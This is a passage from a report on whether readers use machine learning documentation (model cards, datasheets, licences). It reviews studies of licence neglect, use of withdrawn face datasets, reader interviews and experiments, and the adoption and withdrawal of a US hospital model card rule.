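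Of the models trained on datasets with a complete notice, 27.6% kept the notice, as did 5.75% of the applications that used models with one. The first figure comes from a small sample because few datasets supply a notice. The second may include applications that had no duty to keep the notice, since the duty applies to people who redistribute a work, and an application that fetches the model from Hugging Face each time it starts may never distribute a copy.

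Users may rate licences highly yet neglect their terms because they check the licence field only to see whether their use is allowed. An engineer who wants to use a model commercially, for example, sees "MIT" and doesn't think about the notices it requires. That would fit both the questions people post and the missing files, although no study has followed individual developers from asking about a licence to leaving out the files.

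If that is right, these audits miss developers who obey a "non-commercial" license by picking another model, because the model they rejected never appears in their code on GitHub. The conflict rates above therefore describe only developers who went ahead and used the model.

### Datasets that their creators withdrew

A withdrawal is the strongest instruction documentation can carry, because it means people should stop using the model or dataset altogether. In April 2019, the creators of two large image datasets took them offline after critics objected to how they had collected pictures of people. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained photographs of faces, and Duke University's DukeMTMC contained video of pedestrians.

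Peng and colleagues measured how often papers used MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after the datasets were withdrawn. They listed papers that cited these two datasets, a third face dataset called Labeled Faces in the Wild, or anything derived from them, then checked a 20% sample (946 papers) by hand to see which had used the data. Sampled papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times, which scales up to roughly 270 and 365 uses in the year after the withdrawal. The true numbers are higher, because the researchers kept finding derivatives that weren't on their list.

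These researchers may not have ignored a warning, because anyone looking for the documentation in 2020 would have found no statement that they should stop using the data. The MS-Celeb-1M website held only filler text, and Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the data because "the research challenge is over". The DukeMTMC address returned an error. One of its creators publicly apologised for breaking the university's ethics rules, but the explanation never appeared through official channels. The licences disappeared along with the websites.

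Most of them probably didn't look, because researchers mainly worked with derivatives rather than the original. These derivatives, such as a cropped version of DukeMTMC for recognising the same person in different cameras, remained available from other sites. MS-Celeb-1M itself was still on two public archives. Only 6 of the 60 papers that Peng and colleagues sampled included access information such as a web address for the data.

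Usage restrictions, like the withdrawals, were often disregarded. The MS-Celeb-1M licence allowed only non-commercial research. Of 21 GitHub repositories offering models trained on the dataset, 3 repeated that restriction and 18 released their models under licences that permit commercial use.

The dataset Labeled Faces in the Wild came out in 2007 for research, when face recognition was too poor to sell. As the technology improved, companies began using the dataset to advertise, and 41 of the 49 results added to its website after 2016 were commercial. In 2019 its creators posted a notice, which had no legal force, that nobody should use the dataset to conclude that a product was fit for commercial purposes, partly because it included too few people from many groups. Peng and colleagues still found four commercial systems advertising their scores on it.

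MS-Celeb-1M is still in circulation. *How Private is Private?* (October 2026), a paper on hiding the identity of faces in images, lists among its sources MS1MV2, a cleaned-up derivative of MS-Celeb-1M. The paper labels the data research-only, names its origin and acknowledges that the collection "has drawn community scrutiny". The researchers restricted access to their own release and included no images in it. The documentation may have made them more careful, but they still used the data.

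That example is only one paper, and it used a derivative with a well-known past. For the 2020 papers, nobody can say how many authors knew the data's history and how many had simply downloaded a file with a different name. The remedy depends on whether they knew. A notice attached to every copy would help those who didn't know. It would do little about those who did, but a journal or conference could refuse their papers. Peng and colleagues recommend both measures.

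### People who leave no trace

Toma and colleagues found 480,691 models on Hugging Face in January 2024, of which only 9,211 had any discussion. Users' questions therefore provide no evidence about readers of documentation for the other 98%. Some of those models had no users, while others had users who read the card, found what they needed and got on with their work. A study of useful documentation would especially need to include these satisfied readers.

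Organisations are also largely missing from this evidence. A hospital or bank that asked about a model in public would reveal its plans to competitors and journalists, so it has good reason to ask a consultant or its own staff instead. Its software is also usually private, so the GitHub searches behind the licence studies don't find it. If such organisations have lawyers check every licence, the rates of neglect found in public code overstate theirs. Front-line users such as RepairSort's dispatcher are missing too.

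Ajibode and colleagues come closer to reaching the silent users, but they contacted only those with public code and an email address, and about 5% replied. When documentation is missing, these users search the linked code and papers, run small tests, ask the community or switch to another model. One respondent avoids using a model in production if important information stays unclear. Only 8.6% described choosing a model as hard, and 40% found it easy. Ajibode and colleagues attribute this ease to the workarounds, but the answers are also consistent with existing cards being good enough for what most of these users need.

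Switching to another model is probably the strongest reaction a reader can have to a bad model card, and the developer never hears about it. Among people who publish models, 28% said low demand for detailed documentation always or often keeps them from completing it. Some may be right that their users don't want more detail, but others may have lost the users who did, and developers can't tell which has happened.

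## What readers say and do in interviews and observed sessions

Interviews and observed sessions reach people who never post a question on a model hub, and a researcher in the room can see a reader misunderstand a card or give up on it. But the studies are small, with 8 to 30 participants each, and the researchers supplied any documents the participants read.

### Working out what the model is

Crisan and colleagues showed model cards to 30 people and asked them to think aloud. Ten were experts in machine learning, language processing or AI ethics. The other 20 were analysts in finance, media and other industries who used machine learning at work without formal training in it. All the cards described the same model, which labels a sentence as positive or negative.

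One of the ten experts, a doctoral student describing other people's habits, said that some read documentation only when they run into a challenge. The student also wondered how many people would read the whole card in advance once they were on the job. All ten experts said the standard card had too much text to skim easily and doubted that an untrained analyst would understand it.

After exploring the standard model card, almost half of the analysts couldn't say what the model did. Four took it for a general text classifier, and one thought the training dataset was the model. Three who gave the right answer weren't confident in it. Readers struggled partly because they had to combine two cards, one for this model and one for the more general model its developers had started from.

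The researchers then demonstrated an interactive card they had built. It had plainer wording and a short summary, showed accuracy for different groups, and let readers type in their own sentences. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. However, everyone saw the standard card first, so they had already spent time trying to understand the model. Crisan and colleagues acknowledge that the plainer wording and the summary would also work on an ordinary page of text.

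Hugging Face's *User Studies* (2022) had a less favourable result for interactive cards. The company surveyed eight people, including two machine learning engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant, and showed them three card layouts. The participants found an ordinary text card concise, complete and readable. A few really liked an interactive card by Nazneen Rajani, who also worked on the study by Crisan and colleagues, but most found it overwhelming.

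Hugging Face also asked which sections people look at first, and "Bias, Risks and Limitations" came second. This may not reflect what people read, because respondents ranked the sections in nearly the same order as the survey listed them. Their answers to an open question about what they need to know about a model are more useful. Three named its task, two its training and two how to run it, and bias, limitations and the licence also came up. Hugging Face later generated cards for its 200 most downloaded models from the templates it had been testing, and wrote default text for the limitations section. Counts of filled fields since then probably include some of that text.

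### Choosing by reputation, then testing

Engineers seem to rely on the model card for only part of their choice. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 Hugging Face users about how they pick a model trained by someone else. The interviewers did not show them any documents. The engineers described deciding whether an existing model would meet their needs, searching the site by task, downloading a few candidates, adapting them with their own data and comparing the results.

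Almost all participants said a model's popularity mattered, as a sign that other people trust it or that somebody maintains it. They commonly chose models from companies such as Google and Meta. Four checked that a language model's training data suited their task, for example by being in the right language. Two said that industry users need the licence to be explicit.

They had little faith in the evaluation field. Nine of the 12 said that a model's real accuracy or speed often differs from what its developer claims, and two had sometimes failed to reproduce a published result even when they followed the developer's instructions and used the same hardware. For engineers like these, RepairSort's 94% would be a reason to shortlist the model and then test it on their own tenants' requests.

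Ten of the 12 complained of missing information, the most common complaint in the study. But missing information doesn't necessarily stop people from using a model. SpanBERT, a language model with no model card, was the ninth most downloaded model on the site at the time, with 6.9 million downloads a month.

These engineers are probably better at testing models than most deployers. Jiang and colleagues recruited from the users who had uploaded the most models, and the interviewees had uploaded between 4 and 2,500 each. The researchers also decided in advance to ask about a model's origins, whether its results can be reproduced, and how easily it can be moved to other hardware. Limitations and intended use weren't on that list, so we can't conclude much from how rarely the engineers mentioned them.

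### Acting on a warning

The best evidence that a limitations section can change a decision comes from designers. In *Designerly Understanding*, Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues (2023) gave 23 people about 25 minutes to design a feature to help users of an imaginary social network who were sharing articles they hadn't understood. Most participants were user interface designers, and the rest were researchers or product managers. The feature had to use a model that summarises text by picking out sentences. Participants had a shortened version of Microsoft's Transparency Note for the model and 20 articles with the model's summaries. After the first design, participants also received a checklist of design questions and a list of possible harms.

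Liao and colleagues counted how many participants commented on each kind of information, whether while designing or when asked about it later.

| Information provided | Participants who commented, of 23 |
|---|---|
| Possible harms | 13 |
| Factors that impair performance | 12 |
| Example summaries | 11 |
| Design checklist | 8 |
| "Do not use" | 7 |
| Intended uses | 6 |

Nine people made different designs for different conditions, for example by applying the model only to longer articles, and some considered excluding unstructured text after reading that the model handles it less well. Ten tried to give the feature's users information from the documentation. One person read the warning about unstructured text but decided to ignore it, reasoning that few people on such a site would share articles full of charts. That was a good use of the limitations section, though nobody could have detected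 it from the finished design.

The six participants who commented on the intended-use section treated it as a source of ideas rather than a boundary, which its writers may not have intended. The "do not use" section ruled out letting the model trigger automatic actions in "high-impact scenarios", and one participant asked what such a scenario would be. The RepairSort card's entry, requests shorter than ten words, would have been specific enough for them to design around.

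Thirteen people wanted to know how the model picked its sentences, and twelve asked about its training data. Six asked for test results, mostly broken down by type of article. The researchers had left training data and test results out of the document, so this study can't show whether designers would have understood them.

The list of harms needs similar caution because the researchers wrote it themselves and presented it just as the designers were revising their work. The 13 comments show that designers will engage with a warning given to them at the right moment, but not that they would look for one themselves.

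In their usual jobs, many of these people would also have seen the warning too late, because product managers at large companies commonly decide what a feature will do before a designer joins. One designer had mapped out an entire service before finding that the technology couldn't support all of it. About half of the 23 had read some kind of model documentation at work, and many preferred asking a data scientist.

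The analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study did much less with similar material. The interactive card offered them ready-made sentences for testing how the model treated sensitive groups, but most typed their own, and only four said that such features could prompt discussion. One agreed that unintended uses were important but asked how anyone would know what was unintended. Another took "bias" to mean a technical fault in a model's training, unrelated to discrimination. I suspect the task explains much of the contrast. The analysts had nothing to decide, whereas the designers had to choose which articles their feature would cover, and each limitation mattered to that choice.

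### Asking for permission, and asking a colleague

People who work with data inside a company seem to want narrower information from documentation. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 employees of a large technology company twice each in 2020 and, between the interviews, had them fill in a 51-question datasheet about a dataset they had recently worked with. The participants wanted documentation to tell them whether the company's privacy policy allowed a given use, and generally thought other information less essential. One summed up the purpose of documentation as "Keep me out of trouble and keep me from being interrupted".

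Several participants preferred to read the code that produced a dataset, since a separate document can fall out of date. One team came to value documentation after developing a model with a dataset and finding that nobody had recorded where the data came from. It then wrote its own short datasheet, and the field it cared about was the data's origin.

When the same people wrote documentation, they left out much of what an outsider would need. Many did not explain terms that only their own team would know. Five answered more or less "no" when asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for, and others listed only what policy or regulation prohibited. None connected the questions to the responsible use of AI without prompting. Some resented being asked to guess at harms, and one said that a person could abuse any data.

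Outsiders notice when this information is missing. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, in which teams building models on public datasets found the documentation "never sufficient".

It is uncertain how often people inside a company skim the documentation and arrange a meeting instead. Heger and colleagues call the practice common and quote one data scientist's complaint that "most people glance at the wiki page" and then want a meeting. Their first-hand example is an employee who questioned a retiring colleague about a project, which would be sensible however good the documentation was. The researchers also found some direct evidence of careless reading. About a third of the participants misunderstood or ignored the instructions for the comment boxes on the form, and ten of the 14 chose a continuously updated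 dataset when the researchers had wanted one that rarely changed.

### How little supports the common designs

Most documentation formats have never been tested with their intended readers. In Winecoff and Bogen's list of 37 formats, 26 had undergone only a feasibility check, in which somebody fills in the template for a sample dataset or model. This shows that a writer can complete the template, but not whether it helps readers. Another four had no evaluation. The original model card and the datasheet are among the 26, although other researchers have tested them since.

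The evidence on particular design choices is also limited. Support for interactive documents comes from three studies, including one by Liao and colleagues and one by Crisan and colleagues, who also warn that interactivity can overwhelm readers. To support shorter documents, Winecoff and Bogen cite general research on information overload and an analyst in Crisan and colleagues' study who would lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of searching. To support longer documents, they give a hypothetical example of a hospital dataset whose timestamps matter for predicting a patient's progress but not for sorting patients into broad groups. They find arguments both for a standard template, which makes models easier to compare, and for a customised one. Practitioners in one study added technical details to a standard template even after the researchers told them not to.

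Winecoff and Bogen describe the empirical support for documentation's supposed benefits as "mixed" in a version of the review for the Center for Democracy and Technology, the US non-profit where both work. Some of the findings they report come from the studies above, so they aren't independent confirmation. The finding that many non-technical readers couldn't identify a model's purpose comes from Crisan and colleagues' study of 20 analysts, and the one about practitioners who skim and then ask for a meeting comes from Heger and colleagues.

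Much of the workplace research also concerns writers more than readers. Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners about how organisations implement documentation, and concluded that organisations need to decide why they document, what they document and how. Winecoff and Bogen found that organisations rarely prioritise documentation unless a regulation requires it or a client asks for it. That suggests a supplier will give more attention to a customer's questions than to a template, although the interviews Winecoff and Bogen reviewed mostly don't record what customers ask for.

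Most of the models in these studies were also small and did one job. Liao and colleagues avoided general-purpose language models to keep the design task manageable. Nine of their participants or their teams had explored such models, including GPT-3, but none could describe an established process for deciding what to do with them. The researchers doubted that any fixed document would be enough for a model with so many possible uses, and recommended tools for testing it on the deployer's own cases. Commenters on a draft documentation standard from NIST, the US standards agency, wanted plain-language examples and mock templates, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST*.

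### Stated preferences and observed behaviour

The table separates what people told researchers from what researchers saw them do.

| Field | Reader | Stated | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the model | Analysts | Want it at the top | Almost half couldn't identify it from the standard card |
| Intended use | Designers | Helpful for getting started | Used it to generate ideas |
| Out-of-scope use | Designers | Too general | Some kept high-stakes uses in mind |
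| Limitations | Designers | Want more of the factors that affect performance | Some changed their designs or added warnings |
| Ethics and bias | Analysts | Too abstract, for some | Mostly ignored the ready-made test sentences |
| Training data | Engineers | Check that it fits the task; want more detail | Not observed |
| Evaluation | Engineers | Often wrong, so run own tests | Not observed |
| Licence or approved uses | Engineers and data practitioners | Must be explicit; for data practitioners, the main question | Not observed |

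The bottom three rows have no observations because Jiang and colleagues interviewed engineers without observing them at work, and Heger and colleagues interviewed data practitioners and collected forms the practitioners had filled in on their own. So none of these studies observed people using the fields they say matter most for choosing a model or dataset.

What readers say and what they do conflict most clearly over understanding. Liao and colleagues compared six designers with little AI experience with the 17 others. Five of the six didn't look through several of the example summaries, compared with two of the 17. Yet three of the six said they understood the model well, compared with two of the 17, so an interview that asked only about understanding would have ranked the less careful readers higher.

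With groups this small, a few people can produce a pattern. Even if Jiang and colleagues' 12 engineers had been a random sample, nine out of 12 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 47% to 91%. The studies also recruited very different people. Hugging Face's respondents put limitations near the top, while hub users post no questions about them. This difference may be partly because a lawyer and a policy researcher made up a quarter of Hugging Face's respondents.

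People may also want to appear responsible. It is awkward to tell a researcher who studies AI ethics that you never read the ethics section, or to tell the people who built an interactive card that you wouldn't use it. None of these studies can measure how much this affected the answers, and none checked whether the 15 analysts who said they would use such a card ever did. The effect can't have been overwhelming, because many participants were blunt. One of Heger and colleagues' interviewees said "My job is to ship stuff", and one of Crisan and colleagues' analysts said they wouldn't worry too much about ethics and safety.

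The tasks probably distort the results more. Crisan and colleagues paid the analysts $125 for an hour in which reading the card was the job, so those who would normally leave after 40 seconds stayed. Liao and colleagues' designers had no deadline from a manager and no colleague to ask, and they didn't have to find the document. These conditions make reading more likely than it would be at work, so the failures are more informative than the successes. If almost half of a group of paid, attentive readers can't tell what a model does, busy readers are unlikely to do better with the same card. But when a designer in such a session heeds a warning, we learn only that the warning was clear enough to act on. To find out whether anyone would look for it, a study would have to give people a real choice of models and leave the cards one click away without mentioning them.

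## Experiments that test whether documentation changes behaviour

An experiment can separate the effect of a document from the effects of everything that tends to come with it, such as a well-staffed developer, because the researcher decides who gets the document. Few people have run such experiments, and nobody seems to have published one that removes a single field from a model card and records which model people then choose. The existing trials test whole documents, or single messages in settings that resemble documentation.

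### Adding cards to models without them

In November 2022, Liang and colleagues tested whether model cards attract users. They wrote new cards, averaging about 600 words, for 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. All 42 models were created in 2021 or 2022 and previously had either no card or one of at most 100 words. For comparison, the researchers randomly selected 92 other models that met the same conditions and left their pages unchanged.

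The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change. They expressed each model's downloads as a share of its own earlier average so that a few very popular models wouldn't dominate the results. They then subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change in the models with new cards. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changes downloads for all the models alike, such as a busy week on the site.

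The cards went up in two batches a week apart, with different results. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. The average rise, weighted by batch size, was about 12%, and nearly all of it came from the second batch.

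Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and it would have slowed the comparison models too. A few models that happened to become popular in late November would explain the difference just as well. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised trials.

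Even if the 29% rise is real, it can't be attributed to any one section, and some of it may have come through search engines, which have more text to match on a longer page. A rise is also not clearly good, because an honest limitations section should lead some people not to download the model. For example, RepairSort's card would have worked if a housing association whose tenants mostly send short text messages read the out-of-scope uses and decided against downloading the model.

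### Noticing problems with and without a datasheet

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) reports the datasheet experiment that Winecoff and Bogen describe in their review. The 23 participants, most of them machine learning engineers or students, had to plan a system that would detect faces on a jewellery chain's security cameras, then recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Boyd gave everyone 171 sample photographs, about 71% of them apparently of men and 89% apparently of white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Participants thought aloud as they worked for about 25 minutes. Boyd then interviewed them and asked about ethics only at the end.

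| When participants first raised an ethical problem | With datasheet (11) | Without (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the ethics question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the ethics question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Even if the datasheet had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between seven of 11 and four of 12 would occur by chance about one time in five.

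The recordings of how participants used the datasheet are more informative. Ten of the 11 opened it without encouragement. Three remarked on its length and turned to something else, then came back when they had questions about the data. Four participants raised their first ethical problem while reading it. Two of them had reached the answer on confidentiality, which acknowledged that the people in the photographs might not have consented. The other two began to wonder about bias while reading about where the images came from and how the creators had selected them. Boyd counted six occasions when the datasheet prompted someone to recognise a problem, and half of these came from technical passages.

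One engineer read the whole document while repeatedly remarking that its contents didn't matter for the task. The engineer then reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it, saw the answer "No", and said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." A developer who hasn't done the work covered by a documentation field may therefore help readers by saying so instead of leaving the field blank.

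Boyd's evidence on decisions is weaker. All four participants who considered replacing the dataset had the datasheet. That would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, but Boyd could have picked out many other patterns afterwards, so this one needs to be tested in a new study. Many participants worried about privacy, but only two considered doing anything to protect it. One engineer without a datasheet planned to balance the data by darkening the skin in photographs of white people. An engineer with a datasheet had the same idea but dropped it because facial features differ too.

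Everyone in the group without a datasheet had raised a problem by the end of the interview. As Boyd acknowledges, the datasheet may therefore have changed what people thought worth mentioning more than what they could notice. So a colleague who asks "any ethical issues here?" might do as much good as a long document, with far less effort. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds. Boyd's datasheet also stated openly that its source was mostly white and male, which real dataset documentation often wouldn't do.

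Bhat and colleagues ran a small trial of a card-writing tool and concluded that the tool improves documentation quality in the long term. But the trial measured only what people wrote, and no deployer chose a model from the resulting cards.

### Tests of warnings, accuracy figures and length

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have more participants, but they mostly study people using an AI system or judging a proposed one, rather than choosing a model. They still provide evidence about particular fields on a card, because the researchers varied the kind of information it contained.

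*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a trial of a limitations field. The researchers asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system that assesses photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. Each person saw one of five introductions, which contained either no examples, examples of confident predictions, examples of unconfident predictions, both kinds, or both kinds plus a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the prediction. Participants then rated 15 predictions for trust and likely accuracy, and those who estimated accuracy best could earn a bonus.

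Ventura and colleagues tested whether people's trust matched the system's actual performance. Only the introduction with the warning differed reliably from the one without examples, in three of six analyses for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. Because the introduction with the warning also included examples, that comparison can't isolate the warning's effect. The researchers found no significant difference between that introduction and one with the same examples but no warning. Judging by a check before the task, people had taken in the warning, so its failure to change their responses came after reading.

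Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases a person received explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the system's performance, and the introduction added about 3%. Part of that difference comes from the measure itself. The system did better on some sets than on others, so someone who rated every prediction 70 out of 100 would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another. In the raw trust ratings, the two explained nearly equal shares of the variation, 6.4% for the set of cases and 5.4% for the introduction.

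Accurate information can also make people's judgement worse. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black male law graduates will fail the bar exam and that all other graduates will pass. Because most candidates do pass, the model has an impressive-sounding accuracy of 93.7%, but a model that predicted everybody would pass would be right 94.8% of the time.

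The 83 participants reviewed eight candidates alongside the model's predictions. One group saw only the candidates' profiles and the name of the prestigious university the model supposedly came from. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The information about the data and the model's accuracy was correct, but none of it revealed the rule. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other groups. Following the model accounted for 89.3% of the third group's mistakes, compared with 75.3% of the other groups' mistakes. Participants in the first group were the most likely to remark on a problem with race or gender, but only 12 of 28 did.

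The accuracy statistics themselves raised perceived fairness. Participants who didn't see them rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 out of 7 on average, while both groups that did averaged 4.8. The study used panels beside individual predictions rather than model cards, and the researchers chose the contents to mislead. But many real model cards similarly say a lot about how the developer built the model and omit results by group. Reading such a card may make people more confident in the model than if they hadn't read it.

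In another trial, reported in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), extra information about an AI tool made no significant difference to physicians' confidence, their view of the tool's effectiveness or their decision about the patient. The 420 participants, all US family and internal medicine physicians, read written scenarios in which an imaginary tool advised on prescribing an antidepressant or on referring a patient for an ADHD assessment. About half, chosen at random, got more information about the tool. Physicians who were already familiar with AI or had used it did feel that the tool had improved their care.

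Kim and colleagues suggest that overloaded physicians may get little from additional detail. In an earlier study by the same team, patients became more comfortable with a tool when they read a slightly fuller description. Physicians may also have responded differently because they have their own examination to go on, whereas patients, like Correll and colleagues' participants, have little besides the documentation. However, the physicians only reported what they would do, and a null result for more information in general doesn't show whether a particular item, such as a failure rate for patients like theirs, would have changed their minds.

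The most favourable evidence is for length and layout. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a one-page card about an AI system's risks and benefits with a longer report covering the same topics. Each of the 235 participants in the US used the card for one system and the report for another. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. After reading about a system, participants wrote an email for or against it.

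| Group | Email rating out of 5, report | Email rating, card | Time, report | Time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

These are big differences, and the two raters didn't know which document each writer had used. However, both raters had helped design the card, and they gave high marks to emails that covered risks, data, benefits and mitigations, which the card sets out in neat sections. An email could score 5 whether it backed or opposed the system, so the trial shows that the card helped people argue a case, but not that it helped them reach the right decision. Some readers also wanted more detail, and only 58% of developers and 58% of compliance experts preferred the card.

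Bogucka and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues that tested short and long versions of actual model cards on non-experts. Readers found the long version harder to understand but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short one. It's hard to call either result an improvement without knowing how much trust the AI deserved.

None of these trials had a buyer decide how to spend real money, and in all of them participants received the information as part of the task.

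### How to test a single field

Suppose engineers are paid to choose between two text classifiers for a landlord whose tenants mostly send short messages. The classifiers look equally good, but one fails on messages of fewer than ten words, and only the out-of-scope field of its model card mentions this. The researcher shows that field to a random half of the engineers and replaces it with neutral text of the same length for the rest, so that both groups read cards of equal length. The researcher also randomizes the order of the fields to test whether engineers are more likely to act on a warning near the top.

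The cards are one click away, but nobody mentions them. Software logs who opens a card and how far they scroll. The outcome measured is which model each engineer picks. Engineers earn a bonus if their model does well on the landlord's own messages, which gives them a reason to choose carefully.

The number of engineers needed depends on how many would read the field, which nobody knows. Every input in the following calculation is assumed for illustration.

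| Assumed input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Pick the flawed model when the field is missing | 50% |
| Open the card | 60% |
| Read the field, among those who open the card | 50% |
| Switch models, among readers who would have picked the flawed one | 50% |
| Risk of a false positive | 5% |
| Chance of detecting a real effect | 80% |

On these assumptions, 30% of engineers read the field (60% × 50%). Half of them would have picked the flawed model without it, and half of those switch, so the field lowers the share of bad choices by 7.5 percentage points, from 50% to 42.5%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives a sample of about 690 engineers per group, or 1,380 in all.

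Logging who opens the card reduces the number of recruits the experiment needs. Engineers can't know whether the field is there before they open the card, so the researcher can drop everyone who never opened it and still have two comparable groups. Among those who opened it, the assumed effect is 12.5 points, and the total falls to about 810 recruits. If the researcher instead made everyone read the field, the assumed effect would be 25 points and about 110 people would be enough. The smaller sample helps to explain why researchers so often hand participants the document.

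Recruitment is probably the main obstacle. About 5% of the people Ajibode and colleagues invited to their survey replied, and at that rate recruiting 810 engineers would take about 16,000 invitations. Also testing the licence and the results by group would triple the number of engineers needed if each field had its own participants. The same people could make all three choices, but anyone who found a hidden flaw in the first round would presumably start looking for more.

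A model hub could run this kind of experiment with far more people by reordering the fields for randomly chosen visitors and recording what all visitors open and download. Reordering fields is easier to defend than removing them, because hiding a genuine warning from someone about to deploy a model could do harm. The hub would still have to find out what visitors wanted the model for, since a download alone doesn't show whether the model was a good choice for that purpose.

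## Hospitals: a model card requirement introduced and withdrawn

Unlike those experiments, the rollout of model cards in American hospitals comes close to showing what happens when a whole industry receives them and nobody asks people to read them. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required companies that sell hospital record software to supply a kind of model card with their predictive tools. In October 2026 the government decided to drop the requirement, partly because it believed clinicians rarely opened the cards.

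### What the rule required

Doctors and nurses use electronic health record software to record and look up a patient's history, test results and prescriptions. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), an agency in the US Department of Health and Human Services, certifies this software. Software companies don't have to seek certification, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that more than 96% of US hospitals have certified systems.

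ONC introduced the cards through HTI-1, a rule it published in January 2024. The rule covered "predictive decision support interventions". DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) quotes the legal definition, which covers technologies that learn relationships from training data and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision. The definition applies regardless of risk, so it includes both an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. Alerts that follow a fixed medical rule, such as a warning about a known drug allergy, had a separate, shorter list of requirements.

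The rule required the software company to provide 31 items of information, called source attributes, for each predictive tool it supplied. These attributes fall into nine groups.

| Group | Items | What the company had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funding, and what the tool produces |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Uses to avoid; known risks and limitations |
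| Development and inputs | 4 | Patients in the training data, demographic and social inputs, relevance to the setting |
| Fairness process | 2 | Steps to make the output fair and to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Tests on data from elsewhere: who ran them, how, and on which patients |
| Measured performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on the developer's data and on outside data; studies of patient outcomes |
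| Maintenance | 4 | Monitoring of accuracy and fairness; results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | Schedules for updating the tool and correcting faults |

HTI-1's list went well beyond an ordinary model card. It included who paid for the model and how often somebody would check that it still worked, neither of which has a field in Mitchell and colleagues' template. It also included results on data from outside the developer's own sources, because a tool that works in the hospitals that supplied its training data may fail in others. But a company could comply without having any such results. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI* explains that for certain attributes the software could indicate that the information was not available. Those attributes included all four on external validation.

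Each entry had to be in plain language. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to see it directly on the screen, open it in a more detailed view, or follow a link to it. The software also had to let a limited set of identified users record and change entries, which was mainly useful for tools that a hospital had built itself or bought elsewhere. C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) notes that the record company didn't have to describe another firm's tool, even when that tool's output appeared inside the record. A hospital could therefore have a full card for the record company's sepsis alert and none for a competitor's alert on the same screen.

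### The withdrawal

ONC published HTI-5, its proposal to withdraw the cards, on 29 December 2025, three days before the requirement's first anniversary. It proposed removing 34 of the agency's 60 certification requirements and revising seven. One of the revisions included removing the source attributes. ONC also proposed ending companies' related duty to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

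The public could comment until 27 February 2026. ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, counts 14 requirements removed, seven revised and 39 left unchanged. ONC had proposed 34 removals and gave up 20 of them, but it still removed the model card requirement.

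The card requirement ends on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). GAO, the government's audit office, gives the same general effective date in its report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), but lists three instructions that take effect on 1 January 2027. ONC estimates that the rule will save $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year. These figures cover every change in the rule, so they don't show what the cards cost.

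ASTP/ONC's proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), gives four reasons for dropping the model card requirement. The most relevant to reading is that "most clinical users lack the time or technical background" to engage with source attributes during care. The agency added that it had "no publicly available evidence" of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" opening, recording or changing a source attribute.

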